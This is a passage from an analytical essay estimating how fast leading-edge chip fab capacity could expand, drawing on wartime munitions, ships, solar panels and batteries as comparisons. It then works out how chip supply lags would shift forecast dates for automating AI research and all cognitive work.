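| Factory floor space | Perhaps 12-fold | 62% |
| Number of military aircraft | 16-fold | 69% |
| Total horsepower of engines | 27-fold | 82% |
| Value of output | 30-fold | 85% |
| Weight of aircraft | 45-fold | 95% |

Planes became heavier, so counting them understates the growth. The starting year matters too. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for 1939 and 96,318 for 1944. Starting in 1939 instead of 1940 raises the growth rate in the number of planes from 69% to 93%.

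Floor space is the closest equivalent to the number of fabs, and it grew more slowly than any measure of output. Factories produced almost four times as much aircraft weight per square foot in 1944 as in 1940, largely because manufacturers switched from building planes by hand to using assembly lines. In 1943, Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labour needed for a B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours to 18,600. Chipmakers can't repeat this, because their fabs are already highly automated and run day and night.

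The aircraft programme also met some of the obstacles that chipmakers face now. The machine-tool industry was small and specialised, and at some point between 1940 and 1943 almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed its production problems mainly on a shortage of tools. The Martin company's Omaha plant was due to have all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. The time needed to train managers was also one of the main limits on the growth of the five leading airframe companies, which went from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943.

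Ship production grew even faster, from a small base. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945) shows annual deliveries rising from 28 ships in 1939 to 1,949 in 1943. Their total carrying capacity rose from 0.34 million tons to 19.3 million, a continuously compounded growth rate of 101% a year. Most of the 1943 ships were Liberty ships, cargo ships of a simple standard design. Shipyards delivered 2 of them in 1941, 542 in 1942 and 1,232 in 1943. Two ships is too small a base for a meaningful growth rate, but from 1942 to 1943 the rate, calculated the same way, was 82%.

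Shipyard deliveries then fell from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the first half of 1944, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30, 1944* (1945). The yards had begun switching to the faster Victory ship and to special military types, which took far more hours to build. Chipmakers face a similar loss of output whenever they move to a process with more steps.

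### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels are a better example of sustained growth, because demand did not collapse after a few years. New installations rose from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 17 in 2010 and 600 in 2024. That is about 50% a year in the first decade and 29% a year in the next 14 years, when the industry was much larger.

Battery production has grown at a similar pace. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts world output at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Lithium-ion factories made very roughly 25 million in 2010, so output has grown about 80-fold in 15 years, or 29% a year compounded continuously. An error of 20% in the 2010 figure would change the growth rate by less than two percentage points.

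Solar cells and chips both use silicon wafers, but a solar cell needs only about a dozen main production steps, while an advanced chip needs thousands. The metal lines on a solar cell are also about a thousand times wider than those on an advanced chip. Many companies sell equipment for making solar cells, so a manufacturer with money can order another production line much like the last one. Governments also subsidised solar power and electric cars, and Chinese local governments and banks helped pay for factories. Solar manufacturers kept expanding through several gluts that bankrupted some of their competitors, whereas chipmakers have usually cut investment sharply after a glut.

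### Wafer area, transistors and bits

Wafer makers shipped about 5.5 billion square inches of silicon to chipmakers in 2000 and 12.3 billion in 2024. Shipments grew 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate for solar panels.

Chip output appears to grow as fast as solar panel output when it is measured in transistors. Intel fitted about 25 times as many transistors on each square inch in 2014 as in 2002, and the world's wafer area roughly doubled over the same period. If every chipmaker had matched Intel, the number of transistors would have grown about 54-fold, or 33% a year, while wafer area grew 6% a year. The true figure for transistors is lower because many fabs kept using older processes.

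Growth in memory bits can also overstate growth in factory capacity. Micron planned to produce 15% more bits in 2019 from the same number of wafers. A modeller who used bits to estimate how fast memory makers can build fabs would get 15% growth from a company that was adding no wafer capacity.

The choice matters much less for solar panels. The share of sunlight that a typical panel turns into electricity rose by only about half between 2000 and 2024, so most of the 2,000-fold increase in power came from making more panels.

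Wafer area is the right unit for a model that tracks chip improvements separately, as Davidson's does, because a limit based on transistors or computing power would count those improvements twice. The measure should cover all processes, not just the newest. Each new process starts with no output, so its output grows very fast in the first years even if a chipmaker has only converted older production lines, as TSMC is doing with some of its 5 nm tools.

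Denser chips met most of the growth in demand, so chipmakers had little reason to build fabs faster. The 3% growth rate is therefore not a limit on how fast fabs can multiply. The pandemic shortage is a better test of that limit, and capacity grew only about 8% in 2021.

### Advantages that fabs lack

Wartime production could start sooner because car factories already existed to be converted, and conversions can still be quick. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. They estimate that a new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months with unlimited spending, compared with about 31 months for a leading-edge fab in Taiwan to begin volume production. Chipmakers can convert older lines, but this takes capacity from other chips and can be done only once. Wartime conversion was sometimes difficult too. Ford set up an assembly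 line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run but started production later than most aircraft companies, because car-making methods did not transfer easily.

Liberty ships had a standard design, so inexperienced workers could repeat the same jobs. A leading-edge fab also repeats one process many times, and TSMC can copy a fab it already runs. But a small error in any of the thousands of steps can ruin the chips, so new workers learn slowly and mistakes are expensive.

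The wartime industries could also spread the work across many companies. About 50 shipyards built ships for the Maritime Commission in the year to June 1944. *The Production Record* cites an estimate of more than 162,000 subcontractors in the aircraft industry. When machine tools ran short, the government pooled common types and assigned them to the factories that needed them most. A government could do the same with EUV machines, but pooling would not increase the number of machines, and only ASML makes them.

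Government backing is the easiest advantage to copy. During the Second World War, the American government paid for most of the new aircraft factories and owned them, so manufacturers did not have to worry about demand after the war. A government or a group of AI companies could take on TSMC's risk of weak demand in the same way, though TSMC would still have to wait for chipmaking equipment.

### The cases nobody remembers

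People remember these industries because they grew quickly, so an average of them will overstate how fast a typical industry can grow. Denain and Rivière include some less famous cases. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, grows 8% a year, doubling only about every eight years. The war in Ukraine raised growth in small military drones from about 10% a year to 28%. American synthetic rubber output multiplied 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, but it still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

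They compare growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. In the cases they consider most comparable, the factor by which output grows each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. An industry that had been growing 6% a year would speed up to between 48% and 133%:

1.06 × 1.4 ≈ 1.48 and 1.06 × 2.2 ≈ 2.33

Chipmaking did not expand this way in 2021. The calculation fails for chips because it gives a slow-growing industry almost the same boost as a fast-growing one, regardless of what its factories are like. Denain and Rivière designed it for robots, and they point out that the parts most likely to limit robot production don't need cleanrooms or nanometre precision.

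Choosing cases by a rule fixed in advance reduces the bias. Median growth across all five countries in the munitions table is 29% a year, compared with 83% for the United States alone. This sample still includes only countries at war, and none of them kept up the pace for ten years. In August 1945, the main American aircraft, engine and propeller plants cut their workforce from about 1.2 million to 500,000.

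Short bursts of growth may still matter for AI, because Davidson's median takeoff lasts only about three years. But a burst helps only once the factories are built. American aircraft output peaked in 1944, about four years after the main expansion began, and part of the industry had started growing earlier to fill British and French orders.

The economist Alexander Field argues that wartime mass production had little relevance even for the American economy after 1945, because its mix of products and costs was unique. Manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1948. Field is writing about long-run growth rather than the speed of an emergency expansion, but his argument is another reason not to expect a fab boom to repeat the 1940s.

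### Factories without workers

None of these industries had AI to do the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by the physicist Damon Binder, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots replaced all human labour but technology stayed the same. Binder uses data on what 398 American industries buy from each other and how much equipment they need. If the economy reinvested all its output and ran its factories at emergency levels, it could grow 79% a year, doubling in less than 11 months. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, puts the main estimate at roughly one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar estimate for Forethought in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

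The economy would reach this pace after shifting towards machinery, metals and construction, a shift Binder expects to take several years. The pace also depends on fast construction, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could put up buildings in three to six months. Because a builder spends the money gradually, the average delay between spending a dollar and earning a return on it would be two to three months.

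Slower construction matters more when growth is fast, because capital that is tied up could have been multiplying elsewhere. Binder's correction raises the effective cost of capital to reflect this. A simple version with the same average wait for all capital is

growth rate × e^(growth rate × wait in years) = 79%

A three-month wait lowers growth to about 67% a year. A 15-month wait, about half the time a Taiwanese fab takes to reach volume production, lowers it to 45%. So a long construction time alone would not limit fab growth to 22% a year if robots could supply everything else on time.

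One of Binder's readers thought that the need to double leading-edge chip production every year might be the main obstacle to such growth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs and that making more chips could compensate for long lead times, but had not studied the question in detail. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand even if production of older kinds of chips was not. The input-output tables don't show whether leading-edge fabs could expand fast enough, because they average these fabs with much simpler factories.

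The 79% is not a strict upper limit for chipmaking either. A small industry can outgrow the economy for a while by drawing on the rest of it, as American aircraft makers did. Better technology could also raise the limit.

### A range for chip capacity

| Case | Period | Annual output at start and end | Growth rate | Main difference from leading-edge fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American munitions | 1940–1944 | $1.5 billion to $42 billion | 83% | Idle workers and convertible factories |
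| British, German, Soviet and Japanese munitions | 1940–1944 | $15.5 billion to $50 billion | 29% | Simpler products and state control |
| American aircraft, by weight | 1940–1944 | 25 million to 1,101 million pounds | 95% | Switch from hand work to assembly lines |
| American merchant ships, by tonnage | 1939–1943 | 0.34 million to 19.3 million tons | 101% | Tiny base and a simple standard design |
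| Liberty ships, by number | 1942–1943 | 542 to 1,232 | 82% | One year of growth, followed by a fall |
| Solar panels | 2000–2010 | 0.3 to 17 gigawatts | 40% | Tiny base |
| Solar panels | 2010–2024 | 17 to 600 gigawatts | 25% | Few steps and many toolmakers |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 2010–2025 | About 25 million to 2 billion kilowatt-hours | 29% | Many toolmakers |
| Silicon wafer area | 2000–2024 | 5.5 billion to 12.3 billion square inches | 3% | Includes older chips and years of weak demand |
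| Transistors, if all chipmakers had matched Intel | 2002–2014 | 54-fold increase | 33% | Mostly smaller transistors, not more fabs |

The wartime rates above 80% came from conditions that chipmaking can't reproduce. Solar panels and batteries, which have simpler factories and more suppliers than chipmaking, kept growing at 25–29% a year from a substantial base, so sustained growth much above 30% a year would be surprising for leading-edge wafers. At the lower end, TSMC's 2026 budget pays for roughly 15–20% more capacity, even though the company is not making an all-out effort.

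Capacity growth of 15–30% a year therefore seems reasonable while demand stays strong and people still do most of the work. Capacity would double in about four and a half years at the low end and a little over two at the high end. Davidson's 22% is near the middle. His upper limit of 40% might be possible for two or three years if a government took over the financial risk and toolmakers expanded first. AI and robots could push growth higher, but only if they also sped up the production of lithography machines.

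## How many years the hardware lags add

Slow chip supply probably delays full automation of cognitive work by a few months if software keeps improving at its recent pace, and by one or two years if software improves much more slowly. These estimates assume that AI still needs a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is Davidson's best guess for what it takes to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. If the required increase is as large as in GATE, the delay could reach five years or more. Neither Davidson's summary nor Epoch AI's paper on GATE gives a separate figure for the delay, so these estimates come from simple calculations with growth rates. All growth rates in this section are continuously compounded.

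### Published sensitivity results

Davidson varied each setting of the Full Takeoff Model from a conservative to an aggressive value, then ranked the settings by their effect on the length of takeoff. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The next five settings concern research and automation, such as how much faster research goes when effort doubles. Neither growth in chip production nor the delay in adopting new chip designs is in the top seven. But the ranking doesn't cover the date of takeoff, and Epoch AI calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

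Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors comes closer to answering the question. Faster growth in spending on the largest training run brings his date for full automation forward by about two years. In Bio Anchors, that spending grows by only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. In Davidson's model, it keeps growing at 22% a year, and within a few years of the wake-up the developer is also using about 10% of the world's computing power. The two years include the effects of both changes, so faster chip production accounts for only part of them. The work AI does before full automation has a larger effect, about six years.

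Other assumptions move the date more than the hardware lags do. Raising the training requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP moves the date from 2038 to 2050. Davidson assumes that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, and estimates that faster doubling would bring the date forward by two to five years. A fifth of his simulations reach full automation before 2033, and another fifth don't reach it until after 2070.

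Epoch AI suggests that GATE users test severe adjustment costs. If the compute stock is worth $300 billion at the ordinary price and the planner spends $2 trillion a year on hardware, the settings greatly affect how fast the stock grows. After losses, it initially grows at 146% a year with the mildest permitted settings (exponent 3, timescale one year), 56% with the defaults and 12% with the most severe (exponent 5, timescale four years).

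The effect on the date is harder to work out because the planner would respond to steeper costs by spending a different amount or starting earlier. If two exponents give dates a year apart, the difference could also be an error in the solution, so Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

### Adding up the growth rates

If software efficiency, hardware price-performance and the number of chips each grow at a constant rate, the time to full automation is

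years = ln(required increase in effective compute) ÷ (growth of software + growth of price-performance + growth in the number of chips)

The calculation holds the largest training run's share of the world's chips constant. *GATE* starts with software growing at 0.7 a year (doubling every year) and price-performance at 0.275 a year. The table combines these rates with three rates of chip growth: Davidson's central estimate of 22%, and the lowest and highest rates that would not surprise him.

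| Growth in the number of chips | Years for a 10,000-fold increase, software at 0.7 | Years for a 10,000-fold increase, software at 2.0 | Years to cross GATE's gap, software at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 23 |
| 0.22 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 18 |

When software improves slowly, the results for the slowest and fastest chip growth are 1.9 years apart. With software at 2.0, they are about five months apart. Chip growth adds the same amount to the total in both cases, but the total is much larger when software improves quickly.

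The faster rate is closer to recent estimates. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a rate of about 1.85. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate of about 2.6. That figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware and measures the cost of using AI, not of training it, so it is only rough support for the faster rate.

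In GATE, the default requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. Running AI for longer can replace up to 2.5 of these orders of magnitude. The remaining 8.3 would take 16 years with chips growing at 22%.

But software can't grow at 0.7 for that long in GATE, because the default settings limit its total improvement to a factor of 10,000, which it would reach after 13 years. Chips would have to provide the other 6.8 orders of magnitude of the full gap, which would take 42 years with chip growth of 0.10, 32 years at 0.22 and 23 years at 0.40. Fabs would then move the date by almost two decades. The text of *GATE* also gives a higher software limit of 100,000 and calls it highly speculative.

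### Why constant rates are too simple

Growth speeds up as AI takes over research. Five years before full automation, the median doubling times in Davidson's simulations are 2.4 years for software and 2.7 years for price-performance. One year before, they are 0.2 and 0.3 years. Taken together with the chip growth implied by his rule for the world economy, these figures mean that the number of chips accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute at the earlier date and a sixth at the later one. (The medians come from different simulations, so the shares are approximate.)

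Chip production falls behind partly because of how the model in the *Takeoff speeds report* treats automation. AI contributes more to software and hardware research than rising human investment does once AI performs about 25% of cognitive tasks, but for the quantity of chips this happens at about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both figures.

In Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better algorithms add 0.8 orders of magnitude a year while AI crosses the gap, greater spending adds 0.3 and cheaper computing adds 0.2. These rates total 1.3 a year, so a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years to cross. If spending on the largest training run stopped growing, crossing it would take 3.5 years, about ten months longer.

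Treating software progress as independent of chips is the more serious simplification, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving the computing power for research slows software progress by 27%. Software growth would fall from 2.0 to 1.46, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 4.7 years instead of 3.7. This indirect delay of a year is more than twice the direct delay from cutting chip growth from 0.40 to 0.10. The indirect delay would be longer if experiments are harder to replace than the formula assumes.

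The time needed to move data between chips may also limit training runs, however many fabs are built. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that this could severely restrict runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Past that point, extra chips could run more copies of an AI or more experiments, but would do little to enlarge a single training run.

### How a waiting time slows growth

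A waiting time postpones the first new chips, and it can also lower the growth rate for as long as chipmakers pay for new fabs out of the output of old ones. Suppose they order new capacity each year equal to a share s of what they already have, and each order takes τ years to deliver. The capacity that opens today was ordered τ years ago, when the industry was smaller. If capacity grows at rate g, it was then e^(−gτ) times its present size. New capacity as a share of existing capacity is therefore

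g = s × e^(−gτ)

Binder's correction for slow construction uses this formula for a whole economy. If chipmakers order as much capacity each year as they already have, s is 1. Capacity then grows at 100% a year with no wait, but at 30% with a four-year wait.

The last two columns of the table below show how long effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold. These times include the initial period in which no new fabs open, and assume that chipmakers had no fabs under construction at the start.

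| Yearly orders as a share of capacity | Wait in years | Long-run growth in capacity | Years needed, software at 0.7 | Years needed, software at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 57% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2 | 43% | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 30% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 43% | 0 | 43% | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 43% | 3 | 22% | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Ordering 100% of existing capacity every year is far beyond anything chipmakers have done. To grow at Davidson's 22% with a three-year wait, they would have to order 43% a year, the figure used in the last two rows. TSMC could finance orders of about 26% of its capacity a year if it spent 40% of its revenue on new 2 nm capacity. With a three-year wait, those orders would give growth of 16%, in line with the 15–20% that its 2026 budget seems to buy.

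The wait has less effect if a government or AI companies pay for the fabs. A large enough order makes up for the slower growth, but it can't make the first fab open sooner.

### The cases compared

The table shows the delays that result from the main ways of modelling slow chip supply, each applied to the same 10,000-fold increase. Each delay is how much longer the increase takes with a slower supply of chips than with a faster one. Price-performance grows at 0.275 unless otherwise noted.

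| Change in chip supply | Delay, software at 0.7 | Delay, software at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips grow at 0.10 a year instead of 0.40 | 1.9 years | 5 months |
| Chips grow at 0.06 for three years before growing at 0.22 | 5 months | 2 months |
| New fabs take three years instead of opening at once, with orders at 43% of capacity | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| Lead times lengthen with scale | 1.1 years | 3 months |
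| The compute stock stops tripling every year after two years | 1.6 years | 3 months |
| Chips stop improving and their number stops growing | 5.5 years | 11 months |

The second row shows the effect of correcting Davidson's assumption that chip output accelerates as soon as the world recognizes AI's potential. Delaying that acceleration by three years adds only five months because software and chip designs keep improving in the meantime and the number of chips keeps growing.

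The fourth row assumes that lead times lengthen as Edelman and Ho describe. Their five-year delay applies to the value of one company's hardware, but effective compute also grows through better software and cheaper computing, which offset most of the delay.

The fifth row is closest to the present situation. It assumes that the compute stock triples every year for two more years, as it did in 2025, and that growth then drops to 22% a year for the number of chips plus 27.5% a year for their price-performance. Full automation would then come 1.6 years later than with continued tripling, or three months later with fast software. The drop could come sooner and would probably be gradual.

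The last row gives the largest direct delay that chip supply could cause if software growth stayed the same. It leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, which would be severe if the supply of chips stopped growing.

GATE is missing because its cost formula doesn't imply a particular growth rate, so a delay would depend on the whole path of spending.

### Automating AI research

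The shortest current forecasts concern AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI companies could do without human programmers and then human researchers. Its model sets the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group can base this requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI completes, how much AI speeds up programmers, or revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

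Chips therefore enter the model through effective compute, as they do in Davidson's. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to delay it further. They later raised that estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%.

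The forecast dates have since moved much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The revision came from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

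*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) draws on the same METR report. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra's median date in Bio Anchors was about 2050.

A fab started now can't affect a date in 2027, because even in Taiwan volume production begins about 31 months after the decision to build. The number of AI chips available in 2027 depends on fabs already running or nearly finished, and on how many of their wafers go to AI. TSMC could have had more capacity by then if it had raised its spending in 2023 instead of 2025, so some of the delay from slow chip supply has already happened.

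Chips could still make these forecasts too early. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli allows for extra research computing power, which lowers AI's share to about 44% and would lower the speedup from AI alone to about 1.4 times. A forecaster who extrapolates from 1.7 may be assuming that computing power for research will keep growing along with the number of AI researchers.

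### Doing all cognitive work

AI that can do every cognitive task can't replace every worker until there are enough chips to run it. Davidson therefore distinguishes AI that can "perform" a task from AI that can "fully automate" it, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task.

In his model, a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely holds up automation. If training the first AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP, it requires so many chips that the world could by then run about 10 trillion copies. With a lower training requirement, such an AI would arrive sooner, but the world could run fewer copies at first. Below 10²⁸ FLOP, he notes, there might not be enough copies even to speed up research much.

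Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents are based on frontier models, or billions if they are based on efficient open models. If each frontier agent did as much per hour as a person but worked around the clock, the chips could do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion, which is 5 to 26 times as many.

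Closing that gap would take another three to seven years if hardware alone improved, with chips and price-performance together growing at about 50% a year. It would take about 8 to 15 months if the computing power needed for each agent fell as fast as the cost of AI performance has. Faster agents would shorten the wait, and AI doesn't need to replace the physical part of people's jobs to automate cognitive work. But fab delays could easily matter more at this stage than they did for training the AI.

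### Doing all work

Automating physical work also requires robots or other machines, so a fab delay would postpone full automation only if chips took longer to supply than everything else. GATE counts physical tasks but leaves out robots, so its date for full automation depends only on computing power. That date is not comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research.

Erdil, who started the GATE project, expects a longer wait than the AI Futures Project does. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, an earlier interview with Erdil about GATE, covers what brain efficiency implies about AI's requirements, how to train AI for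 long-term planning, and Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. These subjects concern how hard the tasks are more than the supply of chips, so 2040 is not an estimate of how long fabs will take.

Fabs would still have more influence on a date that far away. If chips grew at 22% a year and software at 0.7, effective compute would rise by nearly seven orders of magnitude between the end of 2026 and 2040. It would reach the same level in 2038 if chips grew at 40%, and in 2041 if they grew at 10%. If software grew at 2.0 and 2040 remained the date for 22% chip growth, that three-year range would shrink to about a year and a half. In thirteen years, chipmakers could also build four fabs in succession, with a three-year wait for each, so their decisions in the late 2020s would affect most of the period.
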